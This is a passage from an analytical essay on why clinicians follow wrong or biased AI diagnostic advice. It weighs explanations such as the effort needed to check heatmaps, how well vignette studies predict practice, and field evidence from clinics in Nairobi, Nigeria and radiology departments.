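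A mark on a suspected lung lesion, by contrast, directs the radiologist to one place on the film, and what is there largely settles the question. This may be why explanations raised accuracy in the lung lesion study but had so little effect in the Michigan study.

A feature chart usually has the same weakness as the collarbone heatmap. For the mock patient with a BMI of 52, a chart from the weight-biased model would put BMI at the top. The clinician can confirm in seconds that she weighs 150 kg, but that doesn't show whether her heart is failing. The chart might even be reassuring, since obesity does make heart failure more likely. A chart would make the diagnosis easier to check if it led the clinician to more decisive evidence, such as an earlier ultrasound scan showing a weak heart. An accurate chart of a model that relies on weight alone can't do this, because the model never used the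 scan.

### Objections to the cost theory

The main experiments paid people recruited online $4 for about 20 minutes of work on mazes. Seeing that a path has crossed a wall takes no special knowledge. Clinicians can sometimes use their medical knowledge to recognize wrong advice without an explanation, and they also have to consider their patients and their legal liability.

The theory is also rather hard to refute. Vasconcelos and colleagues predicted that the path would reduce overreliance in the medium mazes, and it didn't, but one can always say afterwards that checking must still have taken too much effort. They partly answer this objection with an experiment that measured the value of explanations in money and found that people valued them more when the mazes were harder. Nobody has a comparable measure of how much doctors value heatmaps.

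On the invented numbers above, if each heatmap takes ten seconds to check, a physician spends about seven minutes for every misdiagnosis avoided. Most doctors would spend that long for a real patient. The theory therefore holds only if participants thought errors were rarer than one in ten, expected the heatmap to help less than those numbers imply, or cared little about getting the right answer in a web survey.

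Evidence from clinicians about effort is limited and mixed. In the sepsis study, participants rated cases 1.08 points harder on a seven-point scale with the treatment comparison than without AI, though fatigue may have contributed because the comparison always came last. One participant said that guessing at the AI's reasons took "a little bit more mental energy". Some of the physicians whom Mansi and Riedl interviewed worried that they or their colleagues would default to the AI on a busy ward. This is a prediction about behavior, but it comes from people who know the ward. In the study by Choudhury and colleagues, one group had 45 seconds for each case and the other had no time limit. The timed group accepted 54% of the wrong recommendations on which it recorded a decision, and the untimed group accepted 49%. The groups saw different cases, so this small difference may have nothing to do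 with time.

The insulin experiment also fits the theory poorly. Doctors did worse when researchers scrambled the reasons given for a sound dose, which suggests that they paid attention to explanations they could not easily verify.

Fok and Weld also hold that, for a single decision, it matters little whether an explanation is faithful to the model. For a biased model this seems wrong. The collarbone heatmap was worth having only because it reflected what the model had used. An unfaithful one might have put the color tidily over the lungs. (They do accept that faithful explanations can help people who are debugging or auditing a model.)

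### Sixty patients and an outcome for each

Three patients may be too few for clinicians to recognize the model's systematic error. If so, they should notice it after seeing many more patients and learning each one's outcome.

*Doctors vs. Algorithms* (Vinas, Blanco and Matute, 2026) reports two experiments in which 223 physicians each treated 60 fictitious patients for an invented disease, Lyndsay syndrome. An AI had labeled 30 of the patients as having high sensitivity to a new drug and 30 as having low sensitivity. For each patient, the physician chose whether to give the drug and immediately saw whether the patient recovered. The labels were meaningless because the drug worked equally well, or equally badly, in both groups.

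| | Experiment 1 (105 physicians) | Experiment 2 (118 physicians) |
|---|---|---|
| Recovered with the drug | 70% | 70% |
| Recovered without it | 20% | 70% |
| True effectiveness (difference) | 50 | 0 |
| "High sensitivity" patients who got the drug | 89% | 78% |
| "Low sensitivity" patients who got the drug | 56% | 37% |
| Rated effectiveness, "high sensitivity" | 69.5 | 67.6 |
| Rated effectiveness, "low sensitivity" | 51.0 | 47.2 |

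Physicians followed the labels when they prescribed, and at the end they still believed the drug worked better in the "high sensitivity" group. In the first experiment, how closely they followed the labels did not detectably depend on their attitude to AI or on how reliable they thought this AI was. This is further evidence against the idea that clinicians mainly need to be more suspicious.

The first experiment is weaker evidence of a failure to learn than it looks. The average physician treated about 27 patients with one label and 17 with the other. With so few patients, the 95% margin of error on the difference between the two recovery rates is about 28 points. The physicians' ratings for the two groups differed by 18.5 points, which is within that margin, so a physician who began by trusting the labels had not seen enough patients to stop trusting them completely.

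The physicians' ratings of the useless drug cannot be defended this way. When 70% of untreated patients recover, no treatment can raise recovery by more than 30 percentage points, yet the average ratings were 67.6 and 47.2 out of 100. The physicians may have understood the scale differently. In both experiments, the rating for "high sensitivity" patients was close to 70, the percentage of treated patients who got better, so many physicians may have reported that figure and ignored the untreated patients.

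Doctors who follow a label can also miss the evidence against it. Physicians who gave the drug to more "low sensitivity" patients rated it more effective for that group, and physicians who withheld it had fewer chances to see it work. Similarly, a doctor who follows the age model and gives antibiotics to an 85-year-old without pneumonia may well count the patient's recovery as a success for the model.

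Vinas and colleagues concede that deference may have been reasonable, since the disease was new to everyone and participants were not told whether anyone had validated the AI. Fok and Weld would go further, because they judge reliance by whether the AI could be expected to do better than the person, not by whether it turned out to be right. The experiments also included no explanations and no group without labels, and the same team had found the same pattern in internet users given labels that it did not attribute to an AI. The experiments show that seeing a series of patients with known outcomes does not automatically lead people to correct a classification they trust, but they did not test what would happen if a doctor saw the same misplaced heatmap sixty times.

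### Lower trust in wrong advice, and half of it accepted

The study by Choudhury and colleagues, whose participants were mostly nurses, also gave feedback after every case, and with real medical content. At the fifth vignette, the first with wrong advice, 28 of the 68 participants (41%) accepted it. Across all 11 wrong recommendations, the acceptance rate was 50%, so there is no sign that feedback made people more selective, although some later cases may have been harder.

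Participants rated their trust in each recommendation before the feedback appeared. On a seven-point scale, they trusted wrong advice 0.77 points less than right advice. This gap could arise without anyone accepting advice they doubted. Suppose the half who accepted wrong advice gave it 5.0, the same as they would give right advice, and the half who rejected it gave it 3.5. The average would then be 0.75 points lower for wrong advice. The gap therefore doesn't establish that people sensed the error and went along anyway, which would fit the theory that checking takes too much effort. The trust score also averages three questions, one of which asks how likely the participant is to act on the recommendation, so it partly measures acceptance.

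In an exploratory analysis, participants' trust distinguished correct from incorrect advice less well on the vignettes they found harder. One would expect this if people recognize bad advice mostly by knowing the answer themselves. Their judgment of the advice would then be least useful on hard cases, where they need it most.

### Which account has the most support

The effort of checking ranks first among these explanations, provided that what matters is whether the check settles the diagnosis. Randomized experiments support it, though not with doctors, and it accounts for the difference between a marked lesion and a colored collarbone. The search for agreement ranks second. Clinicians did this openly in the interviews and think-aloud sessions, but these involved 39 people and no planted errors. Trouble understanding the model's explanations ranks third. It is real and probably easy to reduce,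 but expertise has not protected people as much as it should have if this were the main problem. Not expecting bias ranks fourth, because warnings and feedback achieved little. The lack of a visible pattern ranks last as a reason for the Michigan result, because those heatmaps were supposed to reveal the bias on a single film.

The two leading accounts differ on clinicians who already lean toward the model's mistake. An experiment to separate them would use the Michigan task and have every participant enter a diagnosis before the score appears. Each patient record would contain, several screens in, a finding that nearly settles the diagnosis, such as a normal heart ultrasound in a patient with a high heart failure score. A random half of the clinicians would see that finding beside the score. The rest would see the ordinary heatmap and have to look for the finding themselves, so both groups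 would have the same information but the second would need more effort to find it.

If the effort of checking is the obstacle, having the finding at hand should help clinicians reject wrong scores whatever their first answer was. If clinicians are looking for agreement, it should help those who had disagreed with the score but do little for those who had already made the same mistake. The study would have to include correct scores too, or a group that rejected every score would do best. It would also need many more participants than the Michigan study's 457, because it would have to compare subgroups. An eye tracker could record whether a clinician who followed a biased score had looked at the heatmap at all, which a web survey can't do.

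## How closely vignette answers match clinical behavior

In nearly all of these experiments, clinicians answered questions about written cases rather than treating patients. The 11.3-point loss in the Michigan study can help a hospital decide whether to install a diagnostic model only if such answers at least roughly predict what its doctors will do on the ward. Researchers were testing vignettes long before anyone used them to study AI, mostly because they wanted a cheap way to measure the quality of care.

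### Written cases against actors posing as patients

In the strictest test, a trained actor visits a clinic unannounced and describes the symptoms of a scripted disease. The doctor believes the actor is an ordinary patient, and afterwards the actor records what the doctor did. Weeks later, the doctor answers a vignette about the same patient. Researchers score the visit and the vignette against the same list of recommended actions.

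In 1997, John Peabody and colleagues compared doctors' vignette answers with their care of actors posing as patients. They tested 20 doctors at two outpatient clinics for American veterans, using eight cases per doctor. The doctors completed 76.2% of the recommended actions with the actors and 71.0% in the vignettes, while medical records of the same visits showed only 65.6% (*Comparison of vignettes, standardized patients, and chart abstraction*, 2000). Peabody, Luck and colleagues repeated the comparison with 116 doctors at four sites and found 73% with actors, 68% in vignettes and 63% in records (*Measuring the Quality of Physician Practice by Using Clinical Vignettes*, 2004). Both studies included COPD, one of the three diseases in the Michigan experiment.

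Vignette scores were within about five points of scores for actual practice, and doctors did slightly more for the actors posing as patients than they wrote down in the vignettes. UCSF's *Study finds computer "vignette" to be effective new way to measure quality* (2004) reports that doctors in the larger study knew actors might visit at some point in the coming year. One possible reason for the gap is that this knowledge may have made them more careful with every patient.

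These scores also average many small actions. Each case in the first study had about 21 scored actions, and only about two concerned the diagnosis, the main thing the AI experiments measure.

Average results from vignettes and from practice can agree even when the underlying actions differ. If five of ten doctors prescribe an unnecessary antibiotic to an actor playing a patient, and only the other five prescribe it in the vignette, the rate is 50% both times, but no doctor's vignette answer matched what that doctor did. *Are there valid proxy measures of clinical behaviour?* (Hrisos, Eccles and colleagues, 2009) describes a less extreme case, in which 25 Dutch general practitioners treated a urinary tract infection. They averaged 9.9 actions in the vignette and 10.0 with the actor, but in the vignette they reported fewer of the obligatory actions and more of the superfluous ones than they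 had performed with the actor.

The same review covers a study of 30 Canadian pharmacists. When dealing with actors, the pharmacists did some things that experts had said a pharmacist must not do, and only 30% of these also appeared in their vignette answers. This is worrying for AI research because following wrong advice is also something a clinician should not do. However, this is one small study from 1980, and two of its written cases differed from the actors' scripts.

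Hrisos and colleagues found inconclusive evidence on whether clinicians' own reports, including vignette answers, match their clinical behavior. Only four of the 15 papers they reviewed used suitable statistics. Their search ended in August 2004, three months before the larger study by Peabody and colleagues appeared.

A more basic problem is that none of these studies gave the doctors advice. They tested whether vignettes accurately measure doctors' level of performance, whereas the AI experiments measure a difference between two sets of vignettes. That difference would still be correct if written cases lowered every score by five points, with or without AI, but it would be wrong if they made doctors more willing to accept a suggestion, even if scores without advice matched clinical performance.

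### Clinicians who know the right care and do not give it

In some health systems, clinicians do much worse with patients than in vignettes. *The Know-Do Gap in Quality of Health Care* (Mohanan, Vera-Hernández and colleagues, 2015) studied 340 health practitioners in rural Bihar, India, 80% of whom had no medical degree. Two interviewers presented each practitioner with written cases of a two-year-old with diarrhea and a child with pneumonia. Within two months, an actor playing the father of a child with one of these illnesses visited the practitioner unannounced.

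In the diarrhea vignette, 20.9% of practitioners prescribed potentially harmful drugs, such as unnecessary antibiotics or steroids, without the oral rehydration salts that the child needed. Another 68.8% prescribed the salts together with unnecessary drugs. With the actors, 71.9% offered potentially harmful treatment. In practice, the salts seem to be what practitioners most often left out.

The pneumonia results don't fit this pattern. Practitioners prescribed the correct drugs to 13.0% of the actors but in only 8.8% of the vignettes, and they asked the actors more questions. (The father always came without the child, so practitioners could not examine the patient, and the two situations were not quite the same.)

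Tuberculosis studies found larger gaps. *Lessons on the quality of tuberculosis diagnosis from standardized patients* reports that providers in China were 47 percentage points more likely to order a chest X-ray or sputum test in a vignette than for an actor presenting the same symptoms. In Delhi, the difference was 62 points. *Use of standardised patients for healthcare quality research* reports that most studies that have looked for such gaps have found them.

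Part of the gap may arise because the vignette patients were described as compliant. *Tuberculosis detection and the challenges of integrated care in rural China* reports that interviewers told providers at the start that the patient would follow any instruction. A village doctor who expects a real patient to refuse to pay for an X-ray may not suggest one.

Another Chinese study, *The Agreement Between Virtual Patient and Unannounced Standardized Patient Assessments*, compared providers' scores with actors posing as patients to their scores with patients simulated on a computer. Agreement between the two scores was 0.37 for taking a history, 0.27 for the physical examination and −0.03 for ordering tests, where 1 is perfect agreement. The researchers could match only 146 of the 720 actor visits to a computer case, so the providers they compared may not have been typical.

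*Validation of a New Method for Testing Provider Clinical Quality* concludes that vignettes are a valid measure of what providers know but a much less effective measure of what they do. Users of the vignettes developed by Peabody's group disagree. *Large-Scale Evaluation of Quality of Care in 6 Countries* cites the American validation studies and experimental evidence that when doctors' vignette scores improve, so do their practice and their patients' health. Each view may be right for the setting its evidence comes from. The American doctors worked in organized clinics and, in the larger study, knew that a patient might be an actor. Most of the practitioners in Bihar had little training and spent an average of 1.6 minutes with an actor describing diarrhea.

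The Michigan participants were trained hospital clinicians, so the American results are the better guide to their knowledge. But the gap between vignette answers and practice in India and China is largely due to effort, and effort probably also affects whether a clinician checks an AI's advice. An interviewer's presence encourages a practitioner to try hard, whereas a web survey has no interviewer and no patient. Nobody knows whether the Michigan participants tried harder in the survey than they do at work, which partly determines whether the 11.3-point figure is too high or too low.

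### Emergencies and mammograms

*Surveys in clinical research* reports that most of the evidence for vignettes as a measure of performance comes from low-risk conditions. Acute respiratory failure is an emergency, and the nearest validation study concerns another emergency, severe bleeding after childbirth. In *Assessing Complex Emergency Management with Clinical Case-Vignettes*, Rousseau, Rozenberg and Ravaud (2015) had 30 French obstetricians each manage four written cases in several steps. The obstetricians did not know that two were disguised versions of emergencies they had handled at least a year earlier and that the other two came from colleagues.

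The obstetricians' final treatment choices in the vignettes matched the hospital record in 82% of their own cases and 48% of their colleagues' cases. Memory probably doesn't explain the difference. When the researchers asked the obstetricians to pick the two cases most like ones they had managed, only one of the 30 chose exactly the right pair, fewer than expected by chance. The vignettes therefore captured something about how each doctor practices.

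Vignettes did less well at capturing urgency. In five of the obstetricians' own cases, the doctor had removed the uterus immediately in practice but tried other treatments first in the vignette. *Variation in severe postpartum hemorrhage management* warns that a vignette cannot create the stress of a real hemorrhage and that multiple-choice answers tend to make participants look better than they are. The six-country evaluation also lists postpartum hemorrhage as a condition for which its own type of vignette had not matched practice.

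In *The "laboratory" effect* (2008), nine experienced radiologists read mammograms in a laboratory, including some they had already read in the clinic. They had performed significantly better in the clinic than in the laboratory, and differed less from one another there. If the same is true of AI experiments, participants perform worse than they would at work and may be easier to mislead.

Soh, Lee and colleagues (2013), in *Screening Mammography*, found closer agreement. Ten expert readers each reread 200 mammograms they had read in past work. Agreement between the old and new readings was 0.69 to 0.73 on a scale up to 1, depending on the conditions. When another group of readers read one set twice under identical conditions, agreement was only 0.77, so most of the disagreement was ordinary inconsistency. Soh and colleagues also note that radiologists in earlier comparisons had extra images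 or computer assistance in the clinic that they lacked in the laboratory. Missing information may therefore explain some of the apparent laboratory effect.

Readers in this study tended to perform better in the test than in the clinic, possibly because they found more of the cancers. The choice of films alone could produce that result. The researchers aimed to give each reader ten cancers they had caught and ten they had missed, which sets the reader's clinical sensitivity on these films at about 50%. Anyone who normally catches more than half of such cancers would appear to improve on a second reading, wherever it took place.

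### What the AI vignettes change or leave out

The AI experiments differ from practice in ways that the validation studies did not examine. In both Michigan experiments, participants saw AI advice for six patients, and the advice was bad for three of them. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025) explain in *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* that they balanced the cases this way to have enough data on the bad predictions. A hospital would be very unlikely to keep a tool that was wrong about half of its patients. Participants who noticed that the scores often looked odd may have become more careful, in which case the experiments understate the harm of each error. But participants got no feedback and saw AI advice for only six patients, so this effect was probably small.

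A tool that errs on one patient in 50 could mislead doctors more each time it errs and still do far less total harm than the survey's results might suggest.

Participants also had only a few minutes to get used to the tool. In the later experiment, the team introduced it by showing how it would look if it identified objects in everyday photographs. A doctor who uses a model for a year might discover its weaknesses, or might stop checking it after a long run of good advice. The physicians who treated 60 fictitious patients did not learn to ignore meaningless labels, which makes it seem less likely that doctors would discover a model's weaknesses.

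The measured harm is probably too large because participants couldn't order further tests. The mock patient in the later experiment had no result for BNP, the blood marker of heart failure. On a ward, a doctor who was unsure could order one, ask for an ultrasound scan of her heart, or give a diuretic and see whether her breathing improved. A wrong first diagnosis might then last only a few hours. But doctors take these steps only if they are unsure, and a doctor who saw a confident score of 85 for heart failure could decide that no test was needed. The survey can't measure that harm because nobody could order a test.

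A summary on a screen also leaves out much of what a doctor would notice at the bedside, such as crackling lungs or swollen legs. With more evidence of their own, doctors should be harder to mislead. (Looking typical is a separate matter. Sheringham and colleagues cite an experiment in which 91% of participants considered the vignettes typical of their patients, but a doctor can find a written patient realistic and still treat a real one differently.)

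### Time pressure and responsibility

Unlike clinicians in practice, participants also had no other patients waiting, and their errors had no consequences for anyone. In their *JAMA* editorial, Khera and coauthors expected time pressure in the clinic to compound errors from automation bias, as AuntMinnieEurope reports. Checking a heatmap takes longer than accepting a score, so a doctor with many patients to see will more often skip the check.

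The opposite argument is that doctors have much more reason to be careful with a real patient than in a survey, because a mistake can kill the patient or lead to a lawsuit. In the maze experiments by Vasconcelos and colleagues, people accepted fewer wrong answers when correct ones paid more, and the risk of a patient dying is a stronger incentive than a few dollars. The radiologists who did better in the clinic than in the laboratory also fit this argument.

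Neither side has much direct evidence. The small difference between the timed and untimed groups in the study by Choudhury and colleagues may have nothing to do with time. The editorialists' argument seems stronger for routine patients, since a busy doctor has little reason to question a plausible score for them. Responsibility probably matters more when the doctor already has doubts. If so, doctors would handle believable errors, such as pneumonia in a frail 85-year-old, worse in real practice than in the survey, and strange errors better.

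### How much bias would cancel the benefit

The Michigan results also allow a simple calculation of how often a model could be biased before it did more harm than good. Let *g* be the gain in accuracy when the model is sound, *h* the loss when it is biased, and *p* the share of cases in which it is biased. The average change in accuracy is

(1 − *p*) × *g* − *p* × *h*

which is zero when *p* = *g* / (*g* + *h*).

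| | Without heatmaps | With heatmaps |
|---|---|---|
| Gain with the standard model, *g* (points) | 2.9 | 4.4 |
| Loss with the biased model, *h* (points) | 11.3 | 9.1 |
| Break-even share of biased cases | 20% | 33% |
| Average change if 15% of cases are biased | +0.8 | +2.4 |
| Average change if 50% are biased, as in the survey | −4.2 | −2.4 |

On these figures, a tool without heatmaps helps on balance if its predictions are biased in fewer than about 20% of cases, and a tool with heatmaps helps if they are biased in fewer than about 33%. Heatmaps look more valuable here than in the headline result because this calculation includes a small gain from them on both biased and unbiased predictions. The study was too small to establish either gain, so the difference between the two thresholds could easily be chance.

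Even the individual break-even shares are very uncertain. If the standard-model and baseline figures cover all three diagnoses per patient, while the biased figures cover only the biased diagnosis, the margin of error on each gain is roughly 2.5 points. Without heatmaps, the true gain could then be anywhere from 0.4 to 5.4 points, which would put the break-even share between 3% and 32% if the loss were exactly 11.3 points. With heatmaps, the break-even share would be between about 17% and 43%. These ranges are too narrow because they treat every answer as independent and ignore the uncertainty in the loss.

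On the same reading of the figures, the 20% would instead be a share of diagnoses. Each patient has three diagnoses, and the model biases the score for at most one of them. If clinicians still benefited from the two sound scores, the tool would break even when 61% of patients had one biased score, or 98% with heatmaps. Few hospitals would accept a model that gave nearly every patient a biased score, even if its average performance were good.

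A break-even share also counts all errors equally. In their later paper, Jabbour and colleagues note that failing to treat a cause of acute respiratory failure may do more harm than treating one that is absent. The biased models from 2023 mostly led to extra diagnoses, so weighting errors by harm could raise their break-even share. The same weighting would lower the share for a model that misses heart failure in women.

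Averages are especially misleading when a bias is systematic, because the same group of patients is harmed each time. If 15% of a hospital's patients are 80 or over and its model overrates pneumonia in all of them, the table implies that average accuracy rises by 0.8 points even though accuracy for the older patients falls by 11.3 points.

The thresholds also depend on how clinicians behave outside the survey, but they change only when something affects the gain and the loss by different proportions. If clinicians on a ward trusted the model twice as much, the gain and the loss might both double, and the break-even share would remain 20%. If time pressure doubled the loss from biased scores and left the gain unchanged, the threshold without heatmaps would fall to 11%. If responsibility for real patients halved the loss instead, it would rise to 34%. The dispute over time pressure therefore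 matters about as much to a hospital's decision as whether to show heatmaps.

### Simulated consultations with an AI listening

A newer experiment comes closer to practice by having doctors gather the information themselves. In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026), 13 family physicians in Madrid held 260 spoken consultations with patients played by a language model, which answered only what the doctor asked. In 140 consultations, chosen at random, a separate AI assistant listened, displayed possible diagnoses with brief reasons, and suggested questions to ask. Doctors then submitted up to three diagnoses.

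The assistant made enough errors that the researchers did not plant any. They also ran it during the other 120 consultations without showing doctors its output, so they could count how often doctors reached the same wrong diagnosis on their own. Most experiments on overreliance cannot measure this.

| | Assistant visible | Assistant hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Doctor's first diagnosis matched a wrong suggestion | 57% (29 of 51) | 40% (19 of 47) |
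| Doctor's first diagnosis matched a right suggestion | 82% (73 of 89) | 64% (47 of 73) |

Doctors who saw the assistant's wrong advice gave the same diagnosis in 29 of 51 consultations. When the assistant was hidden, doctors reached its wrong diagnosis on their own in about 40% of such consultations, so most of the 29 matches would probably have happened anyway. The advice may explain the difference of 16 percentage points, or about eight of the 51 consultations. After adjustment, the difference was 17 points, with a 95% confidence interval from −2.7 to 36.8, so it could also be due to chance.

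The second row assumes that the assistant was right in all the remaining consultations and gives a difference of 18 points. Seeing the assistant's diagnosis apparently moved doctors toward it by about the same amount whether it was right or wrong, as we would expect if they could not tell good suggestions from bad ones. Because the doctors always saw the reasons with the diagnosis, the experiment can't show whether the reasons helped.

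The assistant still helped on average, with the right diagnosis among the doctor's three in 74.6% of consultations with it and 62.3% without it, after adjustment. It helped even though its leading suggestion was wrong in 38% of all consultations, above the 20% break-even share from Michigan, because that break-even share assumes errors as damaging as Michigan's. These cases were deliberately difficult, and a wrong suggestion does little harm when the doctor would have been wrong anyway. In the easiest quarter of the cases, doctors did about 8 points worse with the assistant, although the researchers treat this as a hypothesis because they judged difficulty from the same data.

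The setting was more realistic than a written case, but only in some respects. The doctors worked from home with headsets in a quiet room, could not order laboratory tests or scans or look anything up, and knew that a mistake would not harm a patient. At least one author is affiliated with the company that makes the assistant, which is a reason to want an independent replication. Consultations lasted about six minutes with the assistant and five and a half without it, which would add around 12 minutes to a clinic of 20 patients.

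## What is seen when clinicians use AI with real patients

Field studies could show whether doctors follow wrong advice as often on the ward as they do in a survey, but few record enough information to do so. Strong, Rogers and colleagues (2026), in *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, reviewed 140 studies published between 2015 and October 2025, and only 11 were designed to focus on putting a tool into practice. Of the 57 studies that measured trust, 17 observed what clinicians did, such as whether they overrode the AI. None of the field studies below involved a model with a known systematic bias or compared the same advice with and without an explanation, so they can show only how clinicians respond to AI that happens to be wrong.

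### Computer marks on mammograms

The longest record comes from computer-aided detection (CAD), software that marks suspicious spots on a mammogram for the radiologist to look at again. The FDA first approved it for mammography in 1998, and by 2008 American radiologists were using it on 74% of mammograms, according to *Artificial Intelligence Applications in Breast Imaging*.

Computer-aided detection (CAD) looked useful in tests on selected films. In *Comparison of standard and double reading and computer-aided detection (CAD)*, 19 radiologists read earlier mammograms from 120 women, 31 of whom had developed cancer after a screening that found nothing. The radiologists caught 32.2% of the cancers without CAD's marks and 42.1% with them. The share of women without cancer whom they called back also rose, from 16.9% to 23.9%.

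Very few women in ordinary screening have cancer, which makes the trade-off worse than in a group where a quarter do. If five women in 1,000 had cancer and the marks changed radiologists' behavior by the same amounts, then for every 2,000 women screened, radiologists would find one more cancer and call back about 140 more healthy women.

Studies of routine practice showed the drawbacks of computer-aided detection (CAD) more clearly than its benefits. *Artificial Intelligence Applications in Breast Imaging* describes a study of community clinics between 1998 and 2002, in which Fenton and colleagues found that radiologists' overall accuracy was lower with CAD. A 2011 study found more recalls with CAD and no gain in sensitivity. In 2015, Lehman and colleagues also found no benefit in routine screening. However, *Computer-Aided Detection for Breast Cancer Screening in Clinical Settings* describes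 a general consensus that CAD improves detection somewhat. Clinics that adopted CAD may also have differed in other ways from those that did not.

The test on selected films therefore correctly predicted the rise in false alarms but overestimated the benefit for detecting cancers. This is mildly worrying given the Michigan result, where the biased models also did most of their harm through false alarms. But CAD marked something in 82% of the women without cancer in the 2003 test, so its users had constant practice at dismissing its marks, much more than users of a model that is usually right would get.

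### A language model in Nairobi's clinics

In early 2025, Penda Health, a chain of clinics in Nairobi, gave a tool called AI Consult to about half of its clinicians, who were clinical officers with three years of training and a supervised internship. The tool used GPT-4o to review each record as the clinician filled it in, and then showed a green check, a yellow bell or a red pop-up that the clinician had to acknowledge. GPT-4o also wrote a reason for the color and suggested an action.

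Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025), in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, studied 39,849 visits to 15 clinics. Independent physicians rated the records of 5,666 visits without knowing who had the tool. They found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors among clinicians who had it. (OpenAI, which makes GPT-4o, funded the study and took part in the analysis.)

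The tool also ran silently for the other clinicians and logged alerts they never saw, so the researchers could separate the effect of seeing an alert from what clinicians would have done anyway. At first, 35% to 40% of visits in both groups ended with an unresolved red alert, so showing the alerts made little difference. Penda then improved the software's reliability, coached clinicians, and told each one how their rate of unresolved alerts compared with their colleagues'. The rate fell to 20% among clinicians who saw the alerts and stayed at 40% among those who did not.

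At first, the clinicians ignored alerts that Penda considered generally sound, which was the reverse of the problem in Michigan. Pressure from managers also changed their response within weeks. A vignette study measures reliance at one moment, but a hospital can raise or lower that reliance afterwards.

Clinicians scored better on Penda's measure when they cleared an alert, whether or not the alert was right. If a biased model raised a red alert whenever a patient over 80 with a cough went home without antibiotics, a clinician who correctly withheld them would score worse than one who prescribed them to clear the alert.

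### The randomized trial of the same tool

A later trial, run from April to July 2025, randomly assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without the tool. Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues report in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* that treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients in the AI group and 2.0% in the other. After adjustment for clinic and clinician, the odds ratio was 0.77 in the tool's favor. The 95% confidence interval ran from 0.55 to 1.08, so the result is compatible with a modest benefit or none.

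An expert panel also reviewed 1,000 red alerts. It judged 918 definitely or mostly safe and appropriate, 40 neutral, and 42 at least somewhat unsafe or inappropriate. Clinicians followed the advice fully in 195 cases, partly in 573, and not at all in 232.

The panel considered 716 of these 1,000 decisions unjustified. In at most 314 of those, the clinician had ignored the alert or followed a neutral or unsafe one. In the remaining 402 or more, the clinician had followed safe advice to some extent, but presumably not far enough for the panel. Among red alerts, therefore, clinicians followed good advice too little far more often than they followed bad advice.

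The adherence totals combine safe and unsafe alerts. Even if the totals were separate, 42 unsafe alerts would be too few to estimate precisely how often clinicians followed them. If clinicians had followed half, the margin of error would be about plus or minus 15 percentage points.

Red alerts also don't capture an important kind of overreliance, because they appear when the AI objects to what the clinician has done. When the AI overlooks a clinician's mistake, it shows a green check, which gives the clinician a new reason to stop thinking about the case. In the study by Korom and colleagues, physicians found a diagnostic error in 20.5% of the visits where the tool's last signal on the diagnosis was green. That figure combines clinicians who saw the check with clinicians for whom the tool ran silently, so it does not show whether the check did harm. Comparing the two groups on just those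 visits could show whether it did.

### Harmful advice in the earlier version

The most direct count of wrong advice that clinicians followed comes from a study of the first version of AI Consult. When clinicians clicked a button, it gave them several paragraphs of advice, nearly always with some diagnostic reasoning. In *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026), physicians reviewed 1,469 visits from July to September 2024, comparing the clinician's first notes, the advice and the final record.

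The reviewers found potentially harmful recommendations in 115 visits. Clinicians appeared to adopt the harmful advice fully in 25 of these visits and partly in 42, or 58% in total. They acted on beneficial advice only 22% of the time. Follow-up found no resulting harm to patients.

The 58% and 22% figures do not measure the same thing. An audit of the 37 most serious cases found that many were judgment calls, and that in most the AI had left something out, for example by endorsing a wrong treatment already in the clinician's notes. A clinician who then changed nothing could appear to have adopted harmful advice. But a clinician had to change something to benefit from good advice, and in 62% of visits the AI did not lead to any changes.

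The study also had no group without AI. Some of Penda's clinicians would surely have made the same mistakes unaided, as doctors in the Madrid simulation often did. The 58% is therefore an upper limit on how often the harmful advice changed what clinicians did, and the true rate may be much lower.

### Judging care from the patient and from the record

All the Penda ratings came from physicians who had not seen the patient. Abaluck, Pless and colleagues (2026), in *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?*, tested how much this matters at two clinics in Kano, Nigeria. Health workers examined 660 real patients, wrote a care plan for each, and revised it after reading feedback from a language model. A physician then examined and treated the same patient, and later compared the original and revised plans without being told which was which. The health workers' plans were never carried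 out.

The model made an average of 3.75 recommendations per patient, and health workers followed about a third. On tests and prescriptions, its recommendations were about as likely to move a plan away from the physician's as toward it. The health workers were only slightly better than chance at picking the ones that brought them closer. They nevertheless said the feedback helped them provide better care for 95% of patients, and reported an error for only 0.5%. (Reporting an error meant extra paperwork. At the end of the study, 56% agreed that the model sometimes made errors.)

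Academic physicians also reviewed the records of 59 patients, whom the researchers had chosen because the treating physicians saw serious problems or large changes in their plans.

| | Treating physicians, 450 patients | Treating physicians, 59 selected patients | Academic physicians, same 59 patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plans with any error, before feedback | 64.2% | 93.2% | 63.4% |
| Change after feedback (points) | −0.9 | −3.6 | −15.8 |
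| Plans that risked short-term harm, before feedback | 52.4% | 90.5% | 50.0% |
| Change after feedback (points) | −1.8 | −5.0 | −12.5 |

Only the academic physicians found statistically significant improvements. They may have been right, since they had more training and much of the disagreement seems to have concerned patients with uncontrolled high blood pressure. But a language model can make a record more complete and consistent without making it describe the patient any better, and a reviewer who has only the record cannot tell whether the description has improved. This is a reason to discount the 16% reduction in diagnostic errors at Penda somewhat.

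The researchers also ran laboratory tests for malaria, urinary infection and anemia on patients with relevant symptoms, even when no clinician had ordered a test. The feedback led health workers to order fewer unnecessary malaria tests but more unnecessary tests for the other two conditions. It did not significantly increase the number of true cases they would have found.

### Disagreements between radiologists and AI

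In radiology the AI's reading and the radiologist's report both go on file, so counting disagreements is easy. *The AI implementation gap in trauma radiography* covers 959 patients with injuries whose radiologists could use a fracture-detection AI as they saw fit. Counting each fracture and each normal examination as one case gives 1,143 cases. The published accuracy figures imply this breakdown:

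| | Radiologist right | Radiologist wrong |
|---|---|---|
| AI right | 999 | 76 |
| AI wrong | 68 | 0 |

At face value, the radiologists rejected all 68 of the AI's errors, which would mean they relied on their own judgment to an unusual degree. They also rejected 76 of its correct readings, and in 57 of those cases they missed a fracture.

The table contains no mistakes shared by a radiologist and the AI, which would mean, implausibly, that no radiologist followed wrong advice. The most likely reason for the zero is that nobody had grounds to recheck an image on which the two agreed. If both missed a fracture, the examination would count as normal and both would be recorded as correct. This kind of count can reveal good advice that radiologists rejected, but it is very unlikely to reveal bad advice that they accepted.

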